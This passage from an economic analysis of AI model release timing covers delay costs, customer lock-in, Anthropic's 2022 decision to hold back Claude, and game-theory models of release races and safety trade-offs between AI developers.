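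Stern's estimate allows a rough comparison between the extra pay researchers would want if a model were delayed and the sales the developer would lose. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, and they dislike a delayed release as much as Stern's biologists disliked a complete ban on publishing. If jobs that allow publication pay a quarter less than jobs that forbid it, jobs that forbid it pay a third more. The developer would then have to pay its researchers an extra $333 million a year, or about $6.4 million for each week of delay. That is much less than the roughly $100 million a week in sales that GPT-5 added, according to the earlier estimate.

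Even this probably overstates the cost of a short delay, since staff can still publish other work and use the new model themselves. But it assumes that a company can replace researchers if it pays enough. If a whole team left, the company might need months to rebuild it, although that risk would shrink if AI took over more of the research.

Recruitment gives a developer a strong reason to produce an admired model every year or so, but a much weaker reason to release a finished one a few weeks early. Noam Shazeer's departure from Google in 2021 is the clearest case of a leading researcher leaving over an unreleased model, and the company had given him little reason to expect a release.

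## First-mover advantage and customer lock-in

A developer that releases late misses some sales and may also lose the customers for good. The earlier estimates of the cost of delay mostly assumed that buyers would try the new model whenever it came out. If buyers have already chosen a rival and won't switch, the loss could last for years.

### Being first and being better

Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* defines the term as the benefit a company gets from entering a new market early. Lieberman helped start academic research on the idea, but UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip* calls him "arguably the field's loudest skeptic".

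A company can also lead a market because it has a better product, more money to spend, or a better-known name. To isolate the effect of entering early, researchers would have to compare the company with an equally good and equally rich rival that entered later. They rarely can, because skilled companies are more likely both to enter early and to do well afterwards. Fame is especially hard to separate from timing because early entry can produce it. Lieberman counts a place in customers' minds among the resources a pioneer can secure first, though he thinks securing resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

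Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, more than two months before the release of ChatGPT, which people often describe as the first mover in consumer chatbots. Lieberman warns that data on a market may start with the first company to succeed and leave out the pioneers that failed, which makes early entry look more rewarding than it was.

He argues that a first mover can keep its advantage only if the market has at least one of these features:

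- technology that the pioneer can keep to itself
- scarce resources that the pioneer can secure before others do
- switching costs, which are what customers lose in money, time or convenience by changing supplier
- network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it

Rivals tend to match a leading AI model within months, so better technology gives a developer little lasting protection from competition. Chips are scarce, but developers secure them with money and long contracts, not by releasing a model first. The case for releasing early to gain a lasting advantage therefore rests mainly on switching costs and network effects.

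Latecomers have advantages too. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, point out that latecomers can benefit from the pioneer's investments without paying for them, and can wait until it is clearer which technology is best and what customers need. A later change in technology may give them another chance to enter the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. Anthropic probably benefited from ChatGPT, because millions of people had learned what a chatbot could do before Claude went on sale.

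### What stops customers from leaving

A customer is locked in when the cost of switching exceeds the gain from a better rival product. The gain depends on how long the rival will stay better. Suppose a business would have to spend $30,000 of its engineers' time to move to a rival's model that is worth an extra $8,000 a month. If it expects the rival to stay ahead for a year, the gain is $96,000 and it should switch. If it expects the lead to last three and a half months, about the usual time between noticeable rises in the best available test score, the gain is only $28,000 and it should stay.

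Fast progress can make customers more loyal, since a business that expects its supplier to catch up with a rival soon has little reason to move. Switching is easier if the business already has accounts with both companies and has connected both models to its software. It might then cost only $2,000, and the business could move some of its work the same day. Using several suppliers at once is called multi-homing.

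| Source of lock-in | Consumers | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Often strong, because opening the usual app takes no thought | Weaker, because managers review large bills |
| Stored history | Past conversations and saved preferences | Shared projects and saved instructions |
| Connected software | Usually little beyond email and calendars | Often the largest cost, if a company has built programs and checks around one model |
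| Contracts | Mostly monthly subscriptions that are easy to cancel | Sometimes several years, with a minimum spend |
| Staff training | Little | Employees learn one tool's commands and weaknesses |
| Data from users | Can improve the product, but doesn't make leaving harder | The same, although many business contracts limit how developers can use the data |
| Network effects | Weak, since a chatbot works just as well if friends use another one | Moderate, since outside programmers write add-ons for popular tools |

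Consumers may stay with a chatbot out of habit even when a rival has a better model, because any of the leading chatbots can answer many everyday questions. The more details a chatbot stores about them, the more reason they have to stay. They can copy some of those details to a rival product, but few will bother for a small improvement.

The main dispute about lock-in among business customers concerns software integrations. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, describes Claude Code as deeply embedded in the systems that companies use to test and release software and to check compliance. Its analysts put Claude Code's share of business spending on AI programming tools at 54%. They expect a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value in six to 12 months, but think switching costs last longer.

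This argument may apply to the tool but not the model, because some programming tools let users choose between models from several developers. A business can depend on such a tool and still change the model every month. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so it gives the company a stronger hold on customers than selling the model alone would. But AI agents like the ones Anthropic sells can now do much of the work of moving software from one system to another, which probably makes it cheaper for customers to leave.

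Contracts are the one source of lock-in that a developer can create at any time, if it is willing to pay for it. Anthropic, for example, offers discounts for multi-year commitments, which it would have less reason to do if its customers were already unable to leave.

### What a customer who stays is worth

Suppose a customer pays $100 a year and the chance of staying for another year is always *r*. The expected total is:

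100 + 100*r* + 100*r*² + … = 100 ÷ (1 − *r*)

- At 90% yearly retention, the customer is worth $100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000.
- At 50% yearly retention, the customer is worth $100 ÷ 0.50 = $200.

If a delay sends 100,000 such customers to a rival, the developer misses out on $100 million of revenue at 90% annual retention and $20 million at 50%. The developer also has a much better chance of winning customers back at 50% retention, because after five years the rival would have only 3% of the original group, compared with 59% at 90% retention.

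These totals treat a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a customer is worth $400 at 90% retention and $171 at 50%, so the more loyal customer is worth a little over twice as much instead of five times as much. A company that urgently needs cash has in effect an even higher discount rate. Lock-in therefore gives it less reason to hurry than it gives a rich company, although it may hurry anyway because it needs this year's sales.

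Customers may stay with a product because it is the best, so high retention does not prove that they are locked in. A stronger test is whether they stay after a rival releases a better one.

### Studies of how customers choose models

The most detailed public evidence comes from the model marketplace OpenRouter. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses data from the site's public web pages to track daily usage of 249 models from January to April 2025. It examines what happened to rival models when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

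Customers quickly took up all three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two from Google, and the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek did not visibly fall. The two Google models did not visibly take customers from anyone, which Fradkin interprets as growth in the whole market.

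He may have missed some switching. Total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold over those three months, so a rival could have lost many potential sales while its own usage stayed level. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free at first, with limits on each customer's use, so its early figures are weak evidence of what people would pay for.

Because users adopt new models quickly, a model released a month late may still reach its normal level of use within weeks.

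Fradkin also found that customers did not all move to the model with the best scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on one programming test (60.4%, compared with 72.9%), but it was still the most popular model in both programming apps he examined. Lock-in could explain this, but so could qualities that the test did not measure, and Fradkin does not claim to know which mattered more.

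### Using one model or several

All four apps that Fradkin studied used a mix of models. But each app has many users, and users of the programming apps can choose their own model. An app can therefore show a mix even if each user sticks to one model.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) provides a broader and more recent count, using OpenRouter data up to April 2026. Only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and the median application sent all of its tokens to a single model. These results are compatible with Fradkin's, because Fradkin chose popular apps, while most applications are probably small and do one job. Multi-homing may be common among the applications that use most of the tokens but rare among applications overall.

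An application that uses only one model in a given month is not necessarily locked in, since it could switch to another the next month. OpenRouter users have chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so businesses that buy directly from a developer probably switch less.

### Early users who stay

*State of AI* (2026) covers more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use. It was written by employees of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Both firms benefit if customers use many models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate loyalty to any single one.

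The study groups customers by the month they started using a model and counts how many are still active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later, a far higher share than in later groups. The study calls this the "Cinderella glass slipper" effect and attributes it to customers who have a task no earlier model could do, build their software around the first model that can do it, and then have little reason to change.

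If customers left at a constant rate, 40% retention after five months would mean that 17% of the remaining customers left each month and only 11% of the original group remained after a year. A customer paying $10 a month would then be worth about $60 in total. The study suggests that departures slow in these early groups, so the true value could be much higher.

The figures also understate loyalty to the developer, because they track individual models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and a customer who switched to it from Claude Sonnet 4 would count as lost even though they stayed with Anthropic. The release also weakens the comparison between early and late groups. People who joined in May had four months with Claude Sonnet 4 before its replacement came out, while people who joined in August had only one. The late groups might have left sooner because they had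 less time before a better model came out.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, had no loyal early group of customers. Every group left at a similarly high rate. Fradkin found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was adopted very quickly, so fast adoption evidently does not guarantee that customers will stay. Some customers of DeepSeek's models left and later came back, presumably after trying the alternatives.

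The study concludes that a model has only a short time to win these loyal customers. If so, a developer has a strong reason to be first to make a new task possible, but much less reason to rush out a model that does existing tasks slightly better.

Price data from the same marketplace suggest that customers pay for quality even when they could easily switch. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, a blog essay based partly on OpenRouter's figures, reports that closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open-weight ones in October 2026, up from 4.3 times in January. Closed models still accounted for 72% of spending. Part of the price gap must come from closed models doing harder work, so the prices are not directly comparable. Nicolas argues that Anthropic and OpenAI keep their customers by repeatedly releasing the best model, with a median of eight weeks between releases. If so, the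 danger to a developer comes mainly from repeated delays rather than a single late release.

### What business buyers have done

Business spending moved between the leading developers several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp payment data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By September, as described earlier, OpenAI's Astra was taking a larger share of business spending than Claude Fable. OpenAI says its annualized sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to Constantin.

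Buyers also talk about leaving their AI providers. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". So far, businesses seem to have moved mostly between the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nicolas puts their combined share of corporate AI spending at 86%, up from 67% a year earlier.

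But in a market growing this fast, one company can overtake another without a single customer leaving, because so much of the spending is new. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the group of customers it had a year earlier now spent about nine times as much in total. This figure doesn't show how many of them stayed. Suppose ten customers each spent $100 last year. If five leave and the other five now spend $1,800 each, revenue from the group rises from $1,000 to $9,000, so net revenue retention is 900% even though half the customers left.

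In the year to September, 74% of Anthropic's revenue, or $26.1 billion, came from more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for the other 40 million or so customers. A company that spends $2.2 million can afford engineers to connect a second supplier, and it has had a good reason to do so since the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

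### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

Anthropic is the best-known case of a developer losing a market by waiting. It had about 50 employees when it finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME article *Inside Anthropic*. Dario Amodei chose to keep testing the chatbot internally instead of releasing it, partly because he feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023.

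NDTV reports that Amodei later called the decision "very commercially expensive" on a podcast and said Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". He thought the world had probably gained a few months. Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. TIME's co-owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.

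Anthropic gave up a chance to lead the consumer market by not releasing a chatbot before ChatGPT. Nobody knows how good that chance was, and an earlier release might not have succeeded. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and Anthropic, with 50 employees, would have struggled to find the chips to serve that many. OpenAI also had a comparable model nearly ready, so Anthropic's lead might have lasted only weeks. Character.AI launched before ChatGPT and did not keep its lead.

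OpenAI has kept its advantage with consumers. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, four years after its launch, even though rivals had better models during many periods. Users' habits and stored history could explain this, but OpenAI also kept improving the product and offering most of it for free.

The early lead did not keep OpenAI ahead in revenue:

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
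|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | About $10 billion | $17 billion |

The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) summarises that report. OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from 赵's Wallstreetcn article *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*, which draws on the same report. OpenAI's third-quarter figure is its second-quarter revenue plus the 50% growth reported for the third quarter.

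Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole $1 as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents. If Anthropic also recorded only 20 cents of each dollar, and more than about 53% of its sales went through cloud companies, its second-quarter revenue lead over OpenAI would disappear.

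Anthropic seems to keep much more than that. Nicolas cites an analyst who estimated that payments to cloud companies and compute for Anthropic's free users together came to about 20% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Taking 20% off Anthropic's second-quarter revenue leaves about $9.3 billion, still well above OpenAI's $6.7 billion, though the lead is smaller than in the headline figures.

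### How Anthropic caught up

Anthropic overtook OpenAI by selling mainly to different customers. Hobart (2026) writes in *Understanding Anthropic* that Anthropic's early customers were software engineers at start-ups and at the companies keenest on AI. Claude Code became popular with them at the end of 2025. Among business customers, the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users spend at least about 20 times as much a month as people who use Claude without it. Some of the programs they write also call an AI model each time they run, which brings Anthropic more sales.

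Hobart's figures imply that Anthropic took in about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's sales. Two quarters later, Anthropic was well ahead. Engineers could start using Claude Code at work and keep ChatGPT at home, so OpenAI's hold on consumers did little to protect its lead.

Whether Anthropic was a first mover here depends on how broadly one defines the market. Microsoft's GitHub had sold Copilot, an AI programming assistant, since mid-2022, so Anthropic was late to AI programming as a whole, though it was early with agents that carry out long programming tasks by themselves. Lieberman warns that this ambiguity affects research on first movers generally, because almost any successful company is first if its market is defined narrowly enough.

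The consumer market that Anthropic missed has also become less central to OpenAI. 赵 reports that OpenAI expects business customers to provide more than half of its revenue by the end of 2026. Anthropic's delay in 2022 probably cost it much subscription revenue over the following three years, and perhaps lost it a permanent place as the chatbot most people think of first. The company still built a leading model, raised money and won the customers who now spend most.

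Anthropic recovered, but waiting may still have hurt it. If it had succeeded early with consumers, it might have led both markets, or it might have used its limited supply of chips to serve free users and never built Claude Code. It also had investors willing to support it for years. A company that waited and then ran out of money would be less likely to be discussed here, just as failed pioneers are missing from histories of early entry.

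### When being late does lasting damage

Easy switching and hard switching make a late release costly in different ways. Suppose a rival has 1 million customers who each pay $100 a year, and a developer has a better model that would win every customer who leaves the rival. If the developer releases the model a month late:

| | 90% yearly retention | 50% yearly retention |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave the rival that month | 8,333 | 41,667 |
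| Lifetime revenue from each | $1,000 | $200 |
| Total missed | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Part of it missed in the first year | $0.8 million | $4.2 million |

The totals are equal because loyal customers are worth more but fewer of them become available. In an established market, then, lock-in spreads the loss from a month's delay over more years without increasing the total. When switching is easy, the developer takes the loss sooner but can make it up sooner, since half of the customers it missed will be choosing a provider again within a year.

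The calculation is different for a new kind of product because nobody has a supplier yet. If 1 million people choose their first supplier during the month the developer is absent, and it would have won them all, the delay costs it $1 billion at 90% retention and $200 million at 50%. In this case, the delay is five times as expensive when switching is hard, and the developer will win back few of those customers in the next few years.

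Most frontier releases, such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, improve on products that people already use. A few create new markets, as ChatGPT did in 2022 and programming agents arguably did in 2025. Fear of being locked out is therefore a poor reason to hurry most releases, though it is a good reason to hurry the few that create markets.

A developer may not know in advance which kind of release it has. If one release in 20 opened a new market in which a month's delay would cost $1 billion, the average cost of a month's delay would be at least $50 million per release, several times the $8.3 million in the established market. Executives who relied on this average might hurry every release, but they usually know something about what a model can do before they release it. Anthropic's staff, for example, could see in 2022 that Claude was unlike earlier chatbots.

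Long business contracts also push developers to release quickly, but less than competition for new consumers does. A large business that signs a three-year contract in March is unlikely to move much of its spending to a rival's new model in April, however good that model is. But the rival can often compete for the contract before a general release by giving the buyer early access or a demonstration. Consumers choosing their first chatbot can't wait for a product they have never heard of, so developers have a much harder time winning them without a general release.

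## Game theory of release timing

A rival also chooses its release date and may move it if it expects competition, but the earlier estimates mostly treated that date as fixed. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how two companies can both release earlier than either would like, even if neither makes a mistake.

### How a rival shortens testing

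Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied how firms decide when to adopt a new technology. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose two developers finish training equally good models on the same day. Testing and repairs make each model more valuable for ten weeks, after which further delay costs more than it adds. In millions of dollars, the first developer to release, after *t* weeks of testing, earns

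100 − 2(10 − *t*)²

and the other earns 50. A developer with no rival would wait ten weeks and earn $100 million.

If both plan to release in week 10, either can do better by moving to week 9, where it earns $98 million and can't come second. The other developer expects this and considers week 8, and so on:

| Week of first release | First developer earns | Second developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $50 million |
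| 9 | $98 million | $50 million |
| 8 | $92 million | $50 million |
| 7 | $82 million | $50 million |
| 6 | $68 million | $50 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 4 | $28 million | $50 million |

The process stops at week 5, because neither developer wants to release in week 4 for $28 million when it can earn $50 million by releasing second. The first release therefore comes after half the ideal testing time. Each developer earns $50 million, for a total of $100 million, compared with $150 million if one had released in week 10 and the other had followed.

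Pre-emption means acting earlier than one would alone to avoid being beaten by a rival. The developer that releases first gives up the whole advantage of being first by moving so early. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the threat of pre-emption makes two firms' earnings equal in this way, but that the result does not generally hold for three or more.

The release date depends on what second place is worth. If the second developer earns *F*, the first release comes in week

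*t* = 10 − √((100 − *F*) ÷ 2)

The first release moves to week 7 if *F* is $82 million and comes just before the end of week 3 if *F* is zero. Lock-in lowers *F* by keeping customers with the developer that reached them first, and multi-homing raises it.

One developer could also lengthen its rival's testing by promising not to release before week 10. If the rival believed the promise, it would wait until just before that date and earn almost $100 million. The developer that made the promise would still earn $50 million, the same as in the race. In practice it would probably earn less, because it would compete with a better-tested product.

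Two developers may also both wait. Fudenberg and Tirole found that late adoption by both firms can be stable if going first gains little. Suppose releasing together in week 10 would earn each developer $75 million. In the original example, one of them would release in week 9 instead to earn $98 million. But if the other could respond within days, so that going first never earned more than $70 million, neither would have a reason to release early.

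### When each company wants the other to go first

If second place is worth more than $100 million in the example, the incentive reverses. A company that releases second has the usual advantages of a latecomer and can also see how regulators react to the first model. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, for example, a rival with a similar model had some reason to let another company find out what regulators would allow.

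When two developers would each rather release second, economists call the situation a war of attrition. Suppose both models are ready in week 10, the second developer to release will earn $20 million more than the first, and each further week of waiting costs each developer $2 million. Waiting another week is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 10% chance of releasing during it, since 10% of $20 million is $2 million. If each developer releases with a 10% probability every week, neither can do better by changing its plan. The first release then comes about five weeks late on average.

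The same two companies could race to release one model and wait to release the next. They are more likely to race if the model will attract new customers, and more likely to wait if it has an unfamiliar ability that might bring a lawsuit or a government order.

### Not knowing whether a rival is close

Developers rarely know how far along their competitors are. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, modelled researchers who make discoveries in private and decide how long to develop them before publishing. Each wants to improve the work but risks losing the credit by waiting. A developer with an unreleased model faces a similar choice.

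Suppose a developer in the first example thinks a rival has a 20% chance of releasing in any given week. In week 7, the developer could earn $82 million by releasing. If it waits until week 8, it has an 80% chance of earning $92 million and a 20% chance of earning $50 million, for an average of $83.6 million, so it waits. In week 8, it could earn $92 million by releasing, while waiting would bring an average of $88.4 million, so it releases. It would release in week 9 if the rival's weekly chance were 10%, and in week 6 if that chance were 50%.

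Developers therefore test for longer under uncertainty than in the open race, where the first release came in week 5. But uncertainty also lets rivals influence each other simply by making announcements. An announcement that raised the developer's estimate from 10% to 50% would shorten its testing by three weeks, even if the rival had nothing ready.

The calculation treats the rival's chance of releasing as fixed, although the rival is reasoning the same way. Bobtcheff and colleagues modeled both decisions together and showed that when two researchers are alike, the race has only one equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither would change given the other's. They also found that greater skill at making discoveries and greater skill at developing them have contrasting effects on the quality of the work. In AI, faster training makes it more likely that a rival is close, while better testing tools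 let a developer fix more before it releases.

Private testing can also make companies more cautious. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, models two players who receive separate evidence about the same risky project and compete to act first. A player about to go first can infer that the other has held back, perhaps because it has seen bad news. Each player therefore gathers more evidence before acting when the results are likely to be private. A developer that sees a competitor holding back a similar model might likewise wonder whether the competitor's testers have found a problem.

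Developers who already feel confident are the most likely to cut tests short. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), a paper on players who can pay to learn more before taking a risk, shows that fear of a rival leads relatively optimistic players to learn less and act sooner.

Suppose a serious fault would cost a developer $200 million after release, and one more week of testing has a 50% chance of finding it. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that such a fault exists, the week of testing is worth $5 million (5% × 50% × $200 million). If losing the race would cost $40 million, a 10% chance of losing it that week has an expected cost of $4 million, so the developer tests. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $8 million, so it releases. A developer that put the chance of a fault at 30% would value the week at $30 million and keep testing in both cases.

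### Cutting safety to win

In these examples, early release mostly hurts the developers themselves, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which carelessness could bring disaster on everyone. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

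A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is what the paper calls "enmity". Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at *e* = 0.4 a company regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. Low enmity therefore gives the teams a strong shared interest in avoiding disaster.

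Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, so it gains *εes*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case disaster is now more likely by *ε*. It loses *ε*/*n*.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that wins one race in five suffers from its own carelessness only one time in five but gets the full benefit of moving faster.

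Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
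| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about rivals' capabilities raises the risk because a leader that can see a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 1, but 0.8 if enmity is 0.5.

However, adding teams can make the race slightly safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

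Bova and colleagues studied strengthening the shared interest by having every company promise to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and companies regard those donations as 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls to 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56. The leader that is 0.4 ahead would then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72.

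*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total budget among more companies moves money from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them.

These models describe races to build a dangerous AI first, so they apply to the release date of a finished product only if releasing it early could itself cause severe harm, for example by helping criminals break into computer systems.

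### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied that danger in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Their model has a developer, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who breaks into it. The developer can release a new AI model to everyone at once, keep it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, who uses the previous AI model in the meantime.

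The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the published repair, and build an attack. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Once the attack is built, the attacker can do damage every week, though less as more users install the repair.

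Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances for several real AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Ignoring attacks built from published repairs, the estimates imply these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Defender ships a repair | Attacker has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
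| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the defender is ahead. Even then, users take another nine weeks to finish installing the fix, so a longer head start for the defender helps.

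In the game, the developer values the defender's welfare but incurs a loss for each week it withholds the AI model from the public. Damage lowers welfare, and one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on completely unprotected software. With two flaws and a loss of 0.05 units per week of delay, the developer does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start with Mythos Preview. This raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units compared with an immediate public release. Subtracting the loss from delay, 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, leaves a net gain of 2.28.

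The conclusion that some head start is worthwhile is fairly robust. Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the estimated abilities 150 times for each of four model upgrades, using a single flaw, and a head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases. For Mythos Preview, the median head start was 12 weeks.

The length is much less certain. Nobody outside a developer knows its cost of delay, so the paper picks a value that makes the choice interesting. The ability estimates come from the language model GPT-5.1, which played all five roles on an expert panel and converted test scores into weekly chances of success.

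The model also assumes that the developer cares about damage to other people as much as about its own losses. A company that counted only a tenth of the defender's benefit would gain 0.35 units from a 24-week head start and lose 1.2, so it would choose a much shorter one or none. Payments from early users and fear of being blamed for an attack could make up some of the difference.

The largest omission is competition. If a rival releases an equally capable model in week 12, attackers can use that one, and the defender's advantage disappears. The developer then has little reason to keep withholding its own model, and it has already lost 12 weeks of sales. A typical lead at the frontier lasts perhaps 12 to 18 weeks, so a developer acting alone might be unable to give defenders a 24-week head start.

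### When two companies would slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, and can change this at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' full speed. If the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

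In the model, a company's profit rises with its own progress and falls, less strongly, with its rival's. The model compares racing, in which both companies always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they keep level with safety research and a company that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up.

Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's own profit by 82% and cuts its rival's by 33%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If the risk is the same however far the technology gets ahead, the outcome depends on its size:

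| Yearly chance of disaster while ahead of safety | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Racing |
| About 10% to 26% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above about 26% | Pacing |

Each company's profit grows by about 22% a year if both race and about 11% if both slow down. Each loses only 11 percentage points because it also benefits from the other's slowdown, so a fairly modest risk is enough to make both prefer slowing down. A leader that slows down alone gives up more because its rival keeps gaining on it, so it will slow down alone only if the risk is much higher.

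In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but they may still race if each expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing receives a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That small loss is enough to rule out slowing down alone. The companies can sustain pacing in this range if both threaten to race forever once either races.

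Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because companies give up less speed to stay level with it. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall to about 4% and 11%. Patience can also help when the risk grows as the technology gets further ahead, because companies that care more about later profits have more reason to avoid that risk. A company desperate for cash would find pacing harder. If the technology is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

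The paper also covers the case where companies hide new models until they deploy them. One company could then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival noticed. In the example, with a discount rate of 0.3 a year and an 11% yearly chance of disaster, pacing survives only if companies can hide their models for no more than about six months. With an 18% chance, it survives even if they can hide them for nearly three years. Withholding models from the public can therefore make a slowdown harder to sustain. Companies could address this by releasing models publicly or by having an outside evaluator work inside each company and report its progress.

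*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once, so seeing a close rival only gives it a reason to choose a lower one. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies keep watching each other, so they can punish any that speeds up. AI developers make repeated decisions, which fits the second model better, but they may also react to a rival's progress by cutting a particular test short.

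Observing a rival is less helpful when companies distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a company that stops development can't restart. If each company can quickly and reliably see that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If detection is slow, each wants to confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If detection is very slow, or each thinks its rival is too likely to be a company that never stops, they may race until disaster occurs.

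Both papers assume that companies know how large the danger is. In the worked example, a chief executive who put the yearly risk at 5% would race, while one who put it at 30% would slow down, and nobody can settle the disagreement by measurement. Both papers also assume that companies care only about their own survival and profits. Cooperation would be easier if company leaders also cared about harm to the public.

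### People and language models in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's current choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

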